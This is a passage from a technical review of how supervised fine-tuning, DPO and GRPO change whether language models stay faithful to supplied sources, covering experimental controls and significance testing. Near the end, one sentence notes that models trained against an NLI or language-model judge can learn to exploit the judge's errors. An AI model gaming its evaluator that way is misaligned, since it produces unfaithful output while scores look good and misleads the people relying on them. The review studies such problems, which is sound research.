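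The effect of SFT on faithfulness depends on whether the model needs the source to answer the training examples. If a passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model has to read it to learn which instrument she played. Goyal and colleagues call this example context-critical. They call the same example about Einstein non-context-critical, because the model can answer from memory. The model can also use the answer itself, since during SFT it sees the earlier tokens of the correct answer. After the first name in a list of a country's top scorers, it may be able to guess the rest without checking which country the prompt specified.

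To separate the two kinds, the team hid the source and computed the perplexity of each example answer, which is low when the model can easily predict the text. They then removed the 25% of examples with the lowest perplexity. With those examples gone, context reliance barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD.

Their explanation for the timing uses a one-layer transformer that reads a context (Bangkok), a subject (Thailand) and a relation (capital). Suppose a share $a$ of its attention goes to the context and $1-a$ to the subject. In a simplified version of their model, the score of the right answer is

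$$z = a\,v_c + (1-a)\,v_s$$

where $v_c$ and $v_s$ measure how strongly the context and the subject point to that answer. If nine wrong answers each score 0, the right one has probability $p = e^z/(e^z+9)$. The pull of one example on $a$, meaning the derivative of $\log p$, is

$$(1-p)(v_c - v_s)$$

A positive pull moves attention towards the context. The factor $1-p$ means that an example the model already gets right hardly pulls at all.

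Here is one example of each kind, with invented numbers. Emmy and Thailand both have $v_c = 4$, but $v_s$ is 0 for Emmy and 10 for Thailand, because pretraining has linked Thailand firmly to Bangkok.

| Attention on context | $p$ for Emmy | $p$ for Thailand | Pull from Emmy | Pull from Thailand | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.99 | +2.20 | −0.05 | +2.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | +0.57 | −0.85 | −0.28 |

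At first the model does badly on the Emmy example and well on the Thailand example, so the Emmy example dominates the loss and training moves attention to the context. Once all the attention is there, the model mostly gets the Emmy example right, but it no longer uses its strong memory of Thailand and gives Bangkok a lower probability. Training can then reduce the total loss by moving some attention back to the subject. At test time, that shift makes the model favour the remembered answer when a passage contradicts it.

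Two other effects add to the problem. Examples that ask for a fact without giving a source also pull attention towards the subject. SFT can also store new facts in the model's weights. After enough training, the model may remember that Emmy played the violin, and then it no longer needs the source in her example either.

The proof covers two gradient steps of a one-layer model at a suitably chosen learning rate, so it shows only that a reversal can happen. The filtering experiment is better evidence that a similar reversal happens in real models. Attention to the context also rose and then fell while Llama2-7B trained on Alpaca, though Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from that.

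Their remedies only partly help. Filtering lowers performance on standard benchmarks, and many datasets do not mark which part of a prompt is the source. Adding question-answering examples with swapped names, equal to 10% of Alpaca, improved results on the biographies but not on the quotations, and SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless uses the same remedy, adding ConFiQA's altered passages to its fine-tuning data. Because Goyal and colleagues found such a narrow benefit, a gain on similar conflict questions would be weak evidence that summaries also become more faithful.

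### The chat template

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, used needle-in-a-haystack tests to check whether SFT also weakens the simpler ability to find something in a source, which conflict tests do not measure. They hid one sentence, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long irrelevant text, asked about it, and scored the share of its keywords that appeared in the answer. They tested each model 400 times, once for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the sentence.

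Six of eight official instruction-tuned models scored lower than their pretrained versions. The worst fell from 100% to 84.7%, or to 72.0% if the prompt did not supply the opening words of the answer. One model improved from 86.9% to 95.6%, and another barely changed.

Wang and colleagues then removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. All eight instruction-tuned models improved, and the one that had scored lowest recovered to 99.3%. The models could still find the sentence, but less reliably when the text was marked as coming from a user. With the template, they gave less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's. When the team manually increased attention to the user's text, recall for Llama-2-13B-Chat rose only from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. Its score on DROP fell slightly. The shift in attention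 is therefore at most part of the cause.

Developers often apply preference training to official chat models too, as Meta did with Llama 2 Chat, so these results cannot isolate the effect of SFT. The team's own SFT runs isolate it better, and they show that recall depended heavily on the training data. On texts of up to 4,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B had a recall of 98.5% after SFT on UltraChat but only 33.8% after SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT.

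Wang and colleagues blame the scarcity of examples that depend on the user's text. They scored each response by how much attention a small fine-tuned model gave to the user's side of the conversation while processing it. At their chosen threshold, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT counted as context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. But scarcity can't be the only cause. After training on WizardLM, Llama-2-7B had a recall of just 73.8%, well below its recall after training on UltraChat, even though the test texts for WizardLM were shorter. WizardLM's conversations are also much shorter, which may matter as much as scarcity.

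Their remedy adds a special token to the context-dependent instructions during SFT. Users can then include the token when the answer should depend on the supplied text. Accuracy on SQuAD rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. For Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, needle recall rose from 33.8% to 70.1%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The model may also learn to associate the token with other features of the small set of examples that contain it.

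### Fine-tuning with and without a source

A more direct way to test the role of the data is to fine-tune two copies of a model, one with sources and one without. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, did this with 29,000 examples and three pretrained models. For the copy trained with sources, they placed each relevant passage just before the answer sentence it supported, and computed the loss only on the answer. They gave both copies passages at test time and averaged each copy's scores over 11 datasets.

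| Pretrained model | Average, trained without / with sources | Conflict test, trained without / with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 / 59.2 | 54.1 / 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 / 61.5 | 60.7 / 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 / 66.5 | 58.2 / 71.0 |

The gains were largest on the conflict test, where memory gives the wrong answer, but Llama 2's score on one of the other datasets fell by almost ten points. The Llama 3.1 copy trained with sources attended most to the passage for 60.6% of the tokens it generated. The other copy did so for 23.6% of its tokens and usually attended most to its own earlier words.

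A small change in training can remove the benefit. When Lee and colleagues also computed the loss on the passages, so that the model learned to reproduce them, the Llama 3.1 average dropped from 61.5 to 55.9, below the score of the copy trained without passages. They say this happened because the loss on the passages rewards the model for memorising them.

These results need not conflict with context-parametric inversion, even though the sources in the main dataset mostly agreed with what the models already knew. Goyal and colleagues followed one run over time, while Lee and colleagues compared finished runs on different data, which cannot show whether reliance on the context had peaked earlier. An example with a redundant source may also teach less context use than one whose source is essential, but more than one with no source. Lee and colleagues' comparison shows which kind of SFT is better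 for grounding, but not whether either kind improved on the pretrained models, because they do not report those models' scores.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, do report the starting point. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on hard multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. They trained some copies on the questions alone and others with eight one-sentence documents added to each question. For the document-trained copies shown here, all eight documents were relevant and supported the right answer. At test time, the models were given documents supporting the right answer, documents supporting a wrong answer, or no documents.

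| Model | Right documents: before SFT / SFT without documents / SFT with them | Wrong documents | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 60.7 / 49.7 / 73.8 | 15.3 / 26.9 / 8.9 | 23.4 / 32.3 / 23.2 |
| 1.7B | 73.9 / 68.3 / 79.6 | 25.0 / 32.2 / 17.7 | 39.7 / 40.8 / 37.0 |
| 4B | 82.2 / 81.3 / 87.8 | 34.6 / 40.0 / 22.3 | 50.0 / 55.8 / 49.1 |
| 8B | 85.6 / 83.5 / 89.7 | 37.3 / 39.7 / 23.5 | 57.9 / 57.6 / 55.9 |
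| 14B | 85.4 / 86.6 / 89.8 | 36.9 / 43.4 / 28.5 | 63.5 / 64.1 / 58.4 |

This is the clearest evidence that SFT can either improve or worsen a model's use of context. When models were given the right documents at test time, SFT without documents lowered accuracy for four of the five model sizes, by 11 points for the smallest, while SFT with documents raised it for all five.

Copies trained with relevant documents do worse when the documents are missing or irrelevant at test time. Without documents, they did worse than copies trained on questions alone. An unfamiliar prompt format does not seem to be the reason. The team also trained copies with eight irrelevant documents and gave every copy irrelevant documents at test time. The copies trained with relevant documents still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than those trained with irrelevant ones.

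The scores with wrong documents are harder to interpret because they count the true answer as correct. A model that followed its source faithfully would lose points, so the 14B model's fall from 36.9 to 28.5 is partly what a designer of grounded systems would want. But the wrong documents only imply a wrong answer without stating it, so choosing that answer is not clearly faithful either. The result does show that training with relevant documents makes a model more vulnerable to bad retrieval.

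The effect was largest in the smallest model. Training on relevant rather than irrelevant documents widened the gap between accuracy with the right document and accuracy with a wrong one by 42.8 points at 0.6B, but by only 18.0 points at 14B. This fits Goyal and colleagues' account, since a small model can answer fewer questions from memory, so more of its training examples are context-critical.

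Which layers are trained also matters. Uzunoglu and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, or only the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. At 1.7B parameters, the attention-only version scored 9 points higher when given the right documents and 10 points lower when given wrong ones.

Both teams found that as models rely more on the source, they get worse at answering from memory. Lee and colleagues got the best balance in a single model by training on an even mix of examples with and without sources. Using two models and choosing between them based on whether the prompt contained a source did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6. A later stage that starts from a model tuned mainly without sources can make an easy gain that better SFT data could also have provided.

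### Which sources get used, stage by stage

An average may not show which passages a model uses. Wangsajaya and colleagues studied whether a passage's wording predicts that a model will follow it, and how SFT, DPO and RLVR change this. They mainly measured how many words the passage shares with the question, its fluency and its length. They tested models on two sets of questions with counterfactual passages, one of them from Goyal and colleagues, and on a set of claims to verify against evidence.

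For each property, they computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a passage the model followed has a higher value of that property than one it did not follow. An AUROC of 0.5 means the property does not predict which passages the model follows. If the AUROC for length is 0.4, the passages the model follows tend to be shorter.

During SFT, all four models increasingly favoured passages that were fluent, short and similar to the question. The paper's abstract says that SFT favours "high length", but its results and conclusion both say that models increasingly follow shorter contexts, so the abstract is probably wrong. These preferences did not make the models better at using sources. The team trained a Llama-3.2-1B themselves to see the intermediate steps, and its accuracy on the two counterfactual sets stayed around 80% to 90% throughout SFT and DPO. That run shows no obvious context-parametric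 inversion, but the team saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps of SFT, so they could easily have missed an early peak.

A preference for easy passages is a problem for grounded generation because the relevant clause of a contract, for example, may be long, awkward and worded quite differently from the user's question.

The effect of DPO varied. In Llama-3.2-1B it returned the preferences to roughly their level before SFT. In the Tülu 3 version of Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the preference for passages that resemble the question. The two models had different preference data, and the team traces the difference to how the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones:

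| Property | Chosen minus rejected, 1B data | Chosen minus rejected, 8B data |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the question (0 to 1) | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 6.3 | 211.0 |
| Length in characters | −0.1 | 22.0 |

If the chosen answers are consistently easier to read or closer to the question than the rejected ones, DPO may reinforce those features as well as whatever made the answers better. Wangsajaya and colleagues therefore recommend pairing answers that match on such properties.

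The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The models also differ in size and SFT data, and nobody trained one model on both preference sets. According to the paper, the sign of the difference broadly predicts whether the AUROC ends up above or below 0.5. But for word overlap the sign is positive in both datasets, so it cannot explain why the preference weakened in one model and grew in the other, though the size of the difference might. The reading-ease figure for the 8B data appears to be skewed by outliers, since the rejected answers average −166 on a scale where ordinary prose scores between 0 and 100. The pattern was less consistent on the claim-verification set.

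There is even less evidence about RLVR. The paper reports in one sentence that RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects. The team used the finished public checkpoints for this result because a step-by-step run would have taken about 344 hours, 14 times as long as SFT. They expect RLVR to follow DPO because both have the same KL-regularised objective, but the two stages can reward very different things. In Tülu 3, for example, none of the RLVR rewards depended on whether an answer followed a supplied source.

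## How can the gain from a later stage be separated from the gain from fine-tuning?

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to summarise documents, applies DPO, and finds that 80% of its summaries are faithful, up from 60% for the untrained model. How much of the rise DPO deserves credit for depends on what else the team trained. In this invented example, all the other runs continue from the same SFT checkpoint:

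| DPO (80%) compared with | Score (%) | Gain credited to DPO | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 60 | 20 | SFT |
| The SFT checkpoint | 72 | 8 | More training, or better example answers |
| Longer SFT | 74 | 6 | Better example answers |
| SFT on the preferred answers only | 77 | 3 | Chance |

The gain attributed to DPO falls from 20 points to 8 when the team compares the DPO model with the SFT checkpoint, which requires no extra training. It falls to 3 when the comparison model has been trained to imitate the same preferred answers without the rejected ones. Only those 3 points could come from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

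### More training, or better answers?

Continued SFT tests whether the model just needed more training. It should use as much compute as the later stage, but compute can be measured in training steps, tokens or hours. Matching steps does not match tokens or hours, because DPO processes two answers per prompt and GRPO spends much of its time generating answers. Goyal and colleagues found that more SFT can also make a model worse, so a fair comparison uses the SFT checkpoint that performs best on validation data, which may not be the last one.

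SFT on the chosen answers alone tests whether the gain came only from better examples in the preference data. The data is likely to contain better examples whenever a team picks the best of several answers to each prompt. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) use both this control and continued SFT in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*.

In one setting, theory predicts that DPO will do little more than this control. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, considered a version of DPO with fixed chosen answers, in which the current model writes each rejected answer. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

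$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the SFT gradient on the chosen answers, multiplied by $\beta/2$. The second term averages to zero if $y^-$ is sampled from the model, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one for any parameters.

Pan and colleagues then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B both ways on UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 12.7 to 35.8 with SFT on the chosen answers and to 37.6 with this form of DPO. Imitating the chosen answers thus accounted for 23.1 of the 24.9 points gained with DPO.

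This result does not extend to all forms of DPO. In the same paper, a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same chosen answers, with the worst available answers as the rejected ones, scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA. SFT on the chosen answers scored 57.1, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers seemed to help with truthfulness. The theory also assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent. They are not independent when a researcher makes the rejected answer by changing one date in the chosen answer, which is a natural way to build pairs that teach faithfulness.

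### Who wrote the answers?

A later stage often uses a stronger model as a judge. If a weaker model wrote the SFT examples, comparing the two stages is partly a comparison of the two models. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, using one set of chat prompts. When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers and GPT-4 judged the pairs for DPO, DPO raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most base models. But SFT alone, on answers written by GPT-4, matched or beat that whole pipeline. GPT-4 also judged the final test, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, so the result is quite convincing.

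It is also nearly three years old, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a contrary result. Its SFT used answers from a model with 120 billion parameters, while its reinforcement learning used rewards from a 20-billion-parameter model. SFT lowered accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 from 87.6% to 83.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6%. So imitating a stronger model does not always close the gap with reinforcement learning. A study of faithfulness should still use the same prompts for both methods and, if a strong model supplies the reward, use that model's answers for SFT.

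### What if the later stage comes without SFT?

Another useful control is to apply the later stage directly to the base model. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this basic design, comparing SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. If DPO alone had reached 78 in the invented example, DPO would add 18 points without SFT and 8 points after it, and running SFT first would add only 2 points to the final score. Because the gains from the two stages overlap, neither stage's contribution can be given as a single number.

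Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) give an extreme example from school mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They inserted errors into worked solutions, varying the type and position of the error, whether it affected the reasoning or the final answer, and the share of corrupted examples. They used SFT to train 361 versions of the small model OLMo-2-1B, including one on clean solutions, and then applied the same GRPO recipe to all of them. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

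| Starting point for GRPO | Accuracy before GRPO (%) | Accuracy after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on clean solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| SFT on fully corrupted solutions (average) | 13.8 | About 60 |
| No SFT | Not given | 35.0 |

GRPO gained 17 points after good SFT and about 46 after very poor SFT, but both runs ended at about the same score. A team that reported only the gain over its SFT checkpoint could therefore make GRPO look almost three times as effective by doing the SFT badly. Some SFT still mattered a lot, since GRPO without any reached only 35.0%. Misra and colleagues think SFT mainly taught the model the expected format.

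Across all the versions, accuracy after SFT did not predict accuracy after GRPO (the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.00). But there was little variation to predict, since even the worst corrupted version finished within 2 points of the clean one. Accuracy after GRPO was 69.3% when SFT used eight short, wrong sums and 60.9% when it used eight short, correct ones. Wrong sums are unlikely to be better training data than correct ones, so much of that gap may be variation between runs.

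*PriFT* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing SFT methods. A variant called DFT produced a stronger checkpoint than ordinary SFT, but that checkpoint gained less from the reinforcement learning that followed. PriFT's own method produced strong checkpoints and the best final results overall, so good SFT does not have to limit the later stage.

### Which part of the reward matters?

When a reward has several parts, the gain may come from only one of them. Researchers can find out by removing each part in turn and training again. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, did this for abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation of some evidence. Their reward averages three scores: whether the answer is correct, how many details of the evidence the reasoning covers, and whether the reasoning runs from the evidence to the explanation instead of backwards.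 They also trained an SFT control on the same tasks, with synthetic reasoning in the same format. The table shows the average change over 11 new tasks, in points:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on synthetic reasoning | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| GRPO, correctness only | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| GRPO, correctness and coverage | +6.4 | +4.3 |
| GRPO, correctness and direction | +6.3 | +3.9 |
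| GRPO, all three | +8.2 | +7.3 |
| GRPO, correctness only, general reasoning data | −0.8 | −1.7 |

The last row is a useful control that few studies include. It shows that GRPO on checkable problems would not have been enough unless those problems resembled the target task.

How much one component helps depends on what else is in the reward. For the DeepSeek model, adding coverage to correctness alone gained 0.5 points, but removing it from the full reward lost 3.4 points. The components may reinforce each other. But the weights also changed, because correctness counts for half of a two-part reward and only a third of the full one.

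The SFT comparison is weaker evidence because the SFT control did slightly worse than no training, which makes it easy to beat. The synthetic reasoning it was trained to imitate may be the cause. A stronger control would fine-tune the model on its own best answers.

### Is the remaining gap more than chance?

To return to the invented example, suppose the 3-point gap between DPO and SFT on the preferred answers comes from 500 documents. SFT was faithful on 385 and DPO on 400. Both of the following cases fit those totals:

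| | Both faithful | Only DPO faithful | Only SFT faithful | Neither faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 375 | 25 | 10 | 90 |
| Case B | 325 | 75 | 60 | 40 |

McNemar's test uses only the documents on which the models disagree. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split those documents at least as unevenly as the models did. That probability is about 1.7% ($p = 0.017$) for the 25–10 split in Case A and about 23% for the 75–60 split in Case B. The 95% confidence interval for DPO's advantage runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points in Case A and from −1.5 to 7.5 in Case B. A test that ignores the pairing and compares only 77% with 80% gives $p \approx 0.25$ in both cases, so it misses the clear result in Case A.

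*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller, especially if researchers also average over repeated answers.

The items must be independent, though. Ten questions about the same contract are not, because a model that misreads the contract may get them all wrong. Treating each contract as one unit when computing the interval accounts for this. Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci* that the resulting standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

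Multiple comparisons can also produce false positives. If a team tests 20 useless rewards at the 5% level, about one should look effective by chance. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest of $m$ $p$-values to be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

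None of these methods shows what would happen if the team trained the model again. McNemar's test compares two particular checkpoints, but researchers usually want to compare two recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one recipe that differed only in the random seed, which controls things like the order of the data. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 95% interval for the recipe's average, based on these three runs, is roughly 63 to 85. A team that trained one recipe with the lowest-scoring seed and an equally good recipe with a better seed could have reported a gain of over 7 points that was due only to the seeds.

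Testing involves randomness too, because models usually sample their answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each on small mathematics benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs of the same model was 5 to 15 points. When they retested several 1.5B models with reported gains from reinforcement learning, the improvements were within the starting model's variation between runs. One of their benchmarks has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds over 3 points. Scores on a faithfulness test with thousands of documents vary much less, but a conflict test with 50 usable items has the same problem.

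A non-significant result doesn't show that a method has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test can support the conclusion that any effect is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the effect is above the negative margin and whether it is below the positive one. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits. For a margin of 2 points, an interval from −0.6 to 1.6 rules out any effect that matters. An interval from −5 to 7 is also non-significant, but it is compatible with effects well beyond the margin in either direction. Gupta and Gupta use such a test to bound the effect of two of their GRPO recipes.

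The margin is most credible if researchers set it before seeing the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. That paper also compares two samples of answers from the same model. Any difference between them must be noise, so the comparison checks the whole procedure with little extra work.

### Is it RL or data?

GRPO changes which data the model learns from as well as how it learns. The model learns nothing from a prompt whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, so training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. Researchers can separate the effect of this selection from the effect of the training objective by comparing GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). In RFT, the model writes many answers to each prompt, a checker keeps the good ones, and SFT trains the model to imitate them. RFT uses the same prompts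 and checker as GRPO, but the model doesn't learn from failed answers.

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared RFT and GRPO on counting puzzles. A typical puzzle is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median. A program can check the answer exactly. Each training run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used one of three sets of prompts: 100 easy puzzles, 100 of mixed difficulty, or the 73 mixed puzzles that the base model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. On the easy and mixed sets, each method used 19,200 sampled answers. RFT sampled all its answers from the base model at the start, while GRPO sampled from the model being trained over 300 steps.

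Chaudhry made the comparison harder for GRPO by tuning only the baseline, RFT, using 27 trial runs to find good settings. GRPO used a recipe from an earlier paper. Each method then ran with three seeds on each set of prompts.

Chaudhry also registered the hypotheses, and the results that would refute them, before any training run. A difference would count only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds and had the same sign on a separate set of harder puzzles. One prediction was that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage when trained on the 73 selected prompts, since these are the ones from which GRPO can learn. The base model scored 67.3% on the 300 test puzzles, and the trained models scored as follows:

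| Training prompts | RFT (%) | GRPO (%) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Selected | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

GRPO beat RFT on all three sets. The prediction about selection failed, because RFT did 2.7 points worse on the selected prompts than on the mixed ones. Only the comparison on the selected prompts was in the registered plan, and it used unequal samples, with 19,200 answers for GRPO and 14,016 for RFT. The other two comparisons used equal samples, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. The three gaps are similar, so neither flaw seems serious.

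Two further GRPO runs on the mixed prompts used rewards that did not depend on correctness. A random reward gave 47.7%, and a reward for stating an answer in the right format gave 63.7%, both below the base model. The reward for correct answers therefore mattered, although each control had only one seed.

Chaudhry also tried three rounds of RFT, each using new answers from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The other 7.7 could come from learning from failures, fresher samples, a higher learning rate or the larger number of samples, and the experiment cannot separate these. Even the 3.2 is uncertain, because testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

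The main reason for doubt is that one round of RFT hardly improved on the base model. Most of the answers it kept were to easy puzzles, and only 595 of the 7,961 from the mixed set were to hard ones. GRPO made most of its gains on hard puzzles, so keeping an equal number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap. Chaudhry also cites earlier studies in which filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO when it drew new answers from the current model at every iteration. This is good evidence against a single round of RFT, but not against filtering and imitation in general.

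Researchers can use the same design to study faithfulness, but they can't assume the gap will be the same size. Counting puzzles test reasoning, and their answers can be checked without error. Checking whether a summary is faithful requires an NLI classifier or a language-model judge, and models trained with either RFT or GRPO can learn to exploit its errors. Which method works better may also depend on the model. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on identical data for vision-language models, and found that SFT did better on weaker models while reinforcement learning gained more from larger models and richer data.

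### A checklist for the evidence

Few studies of faithfulness have all of these controls. A study without them can still show that a recipe works, but it provides less evidence about why.

- Did the researchers score the exact checkpoint from which the later stage began, and was its SFT any good?
- Did SFT get the same prompts, a similar amount of extra training and answers from an equally strong model?
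- Did they train a control on only the preferred or highest-scoring answers?
- If the reward had several parts, what happened when they removed each one?
- Did an evaluator that supplied none of the reward confirm the gain?
- Did they compare the models item by item, and repeat the training with several seeds?
- If they found no effect, how large an effect could they have missed?

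## Does preference training make summaries more faithful?

Preference training has made summaries more faithful in most published comparisons, but its lead over good SFT is often only a few points. The size of that lead depends on how the researchers made the preference pairs and which SFT model they chose as the baseline.

### What each kind of pair teaches

A preference pair for summarisation is one source text with two summaries of it. From such pairs, the model learns to avoid whatever usually sets the rejected summaries apart. These invented pairs for Passage A show five ways of making them:

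| How the pair is made | Preferred summary | Rejected summary | What training discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose | The Forth Bridge, a famous railway bridge, opened in 1890. | Rail bridge. Opened 1890. | Whatever readers dislike, such as a curt style |
| A model judge scores several summaries | A railway bridge over the Firth of Forth that opened in 1890. | A bridge over the Firth of Forth. | Errors and omissions that the judge notices |
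| A detector flags errors and the model revises | A railway bridge that opened in 1890. | A railway bridge by John Fowler that opened in 1890. | Claims that the detector flags |
| A program inserts errors | A railway bridge that opened in 1890. | A railway bridge that opened in 1893. | The kinds of error inserted |
| The model writes one summary cautiously and one at random | A railway bridge that opened in 1890. | Bridge harbour the purple 1890 trains. | Improbable wording, with any errors it brings |

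People don't necessarily choose the more faithful summary. Choi and colleagues studied GPT-J, a 6B model already trained with SFT on Reddit posts and their summaries. They measured faithfulness with AlignScore, a learned measure of how well a source supports a text. The model scored 89.2 out of 100 after SFT, 88.1 after further training on human choices with DPO, and 83.1 with PPO instead.

Human feedback works better when annotators check each summary against its source. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,000 pairs from such checks, and its summaries became more faithful, complete and concise. But the checks are expensive, and the paper cites a cost of over $30,000 for 2,025 summaries.

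Song and colleagues mainly used a model judge instead. Thirteen models summarised documents from seven datasets, and the judge scored the results. A preferred summary had to score at least 80%, and a rejected one had to score at least 20 points lower than its partner (or 4 out of 5 and one point lower on the coarser scales). They tried four ways of scoring, each with the same number of pairs:

| Judge and scoring | Correlation with human scores | Faithfulness after DPO (%) |
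|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, one overall score | 0.36 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, one overall score | 0.47 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, three separate scores from 1 to 5 | 0.59 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, checking each sentence and key fact | 0.65 | 93.1 |

Training with the weak judge made the model less faithful. When summaries were instead given three coarse scores from 1 to 5, 81% of the rejected ones came from older models such as BART, compared with 31% under the detailed checks. The coarse pairs therefore mostly contrasted old models with new ones, and a model could learn the newer style from them without learning much about whether the source supports a summary.

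Inserting errors gives more control over what differs within a pair. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) start with a reference summary and have a language model replace its names, dates and other entities with false values. The model then rewrites some sentences to add details that the source doesn't support. They keep the style similar so that training focuses on the errors.

The amount of inserted error seemed to matter. For a 0.5B model, false entities alone gave 71% faithfulness, slightly below the 73% without inserted errors. Adding unsupported details to one sentence raised it to 77%, but adding them to half or more of the sentences gave 71% again. The standard deviation for the best recipe was 4 points, so some of these differences may be noise.

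Song and colleagues also tried SynFacEdit, another set of inserted-error pairs, which covers clinical notes. Judging by the averages they report, DPO on about 5,000 of these pairs lowered Llama 3 8B's faithfulness from 86% to about 79%. They attribute the drop to the set's small size and clinical focus. But 5,000 of their own pairs raised faithfulness to 91%, so size can't be the main reason.

Choi and colleagues' method, Model-based Preference Optimization (MPO), builds preference pairs without a judge or a detector. The preferred summary comes from beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, and the rejected one comes from random sampling. For GPT-J, they made the sampling so random that the rejected summaries had an average AlignScore of only 24.7. When the rejected summaries came instead from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, the trained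 model's AlignScore fell to 52.0 and its ROUGE-L to 0.9. The two summaries in each pair were too similar, and making the rejected one less likely probably damaged the preferred one too.

### How much does DPO add to SFT?

MPO is the clearest test of a later stage in sequence, because training continued from a model that had gone through SFT on the same summarisation task. Choi and colleagues also ran the two most useful controls, continued SFT on new human-written summaries and SFT on the preferred summaries alone. These are the AlignScores with beam search on Reddit posts (TL;DR) and BBC articles (XSum):

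| Test and model | SFT | Continued SFT | SFT on preferred only | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.2 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| TL;DR, Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| TL;DR, Llama 2 7B | 84.9 | 87.9 | 81.1 | 85.3 |
| XSum, GPT-J | 64.0 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 65.3 |
| XSum, Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 65.0 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
| XSum, Llama 2 7B | 65.8 | 67.2 | 47.0 | 67.3 |

MPO scored 0.4 to 4.3 points higher than the original SFT checkpoint in all six cases. It also scored higher than the best SFT version in four cases, but lower in the other two. Its ROUGE-L was lower than the SFT checkpoint's in four of the six cases, but never by more than 0.7 points. For GPT-J on TL;DR, ROUGE-L fell from 26.7 to 26.1. Such a small drop is weak evidence about faithfulness either way.

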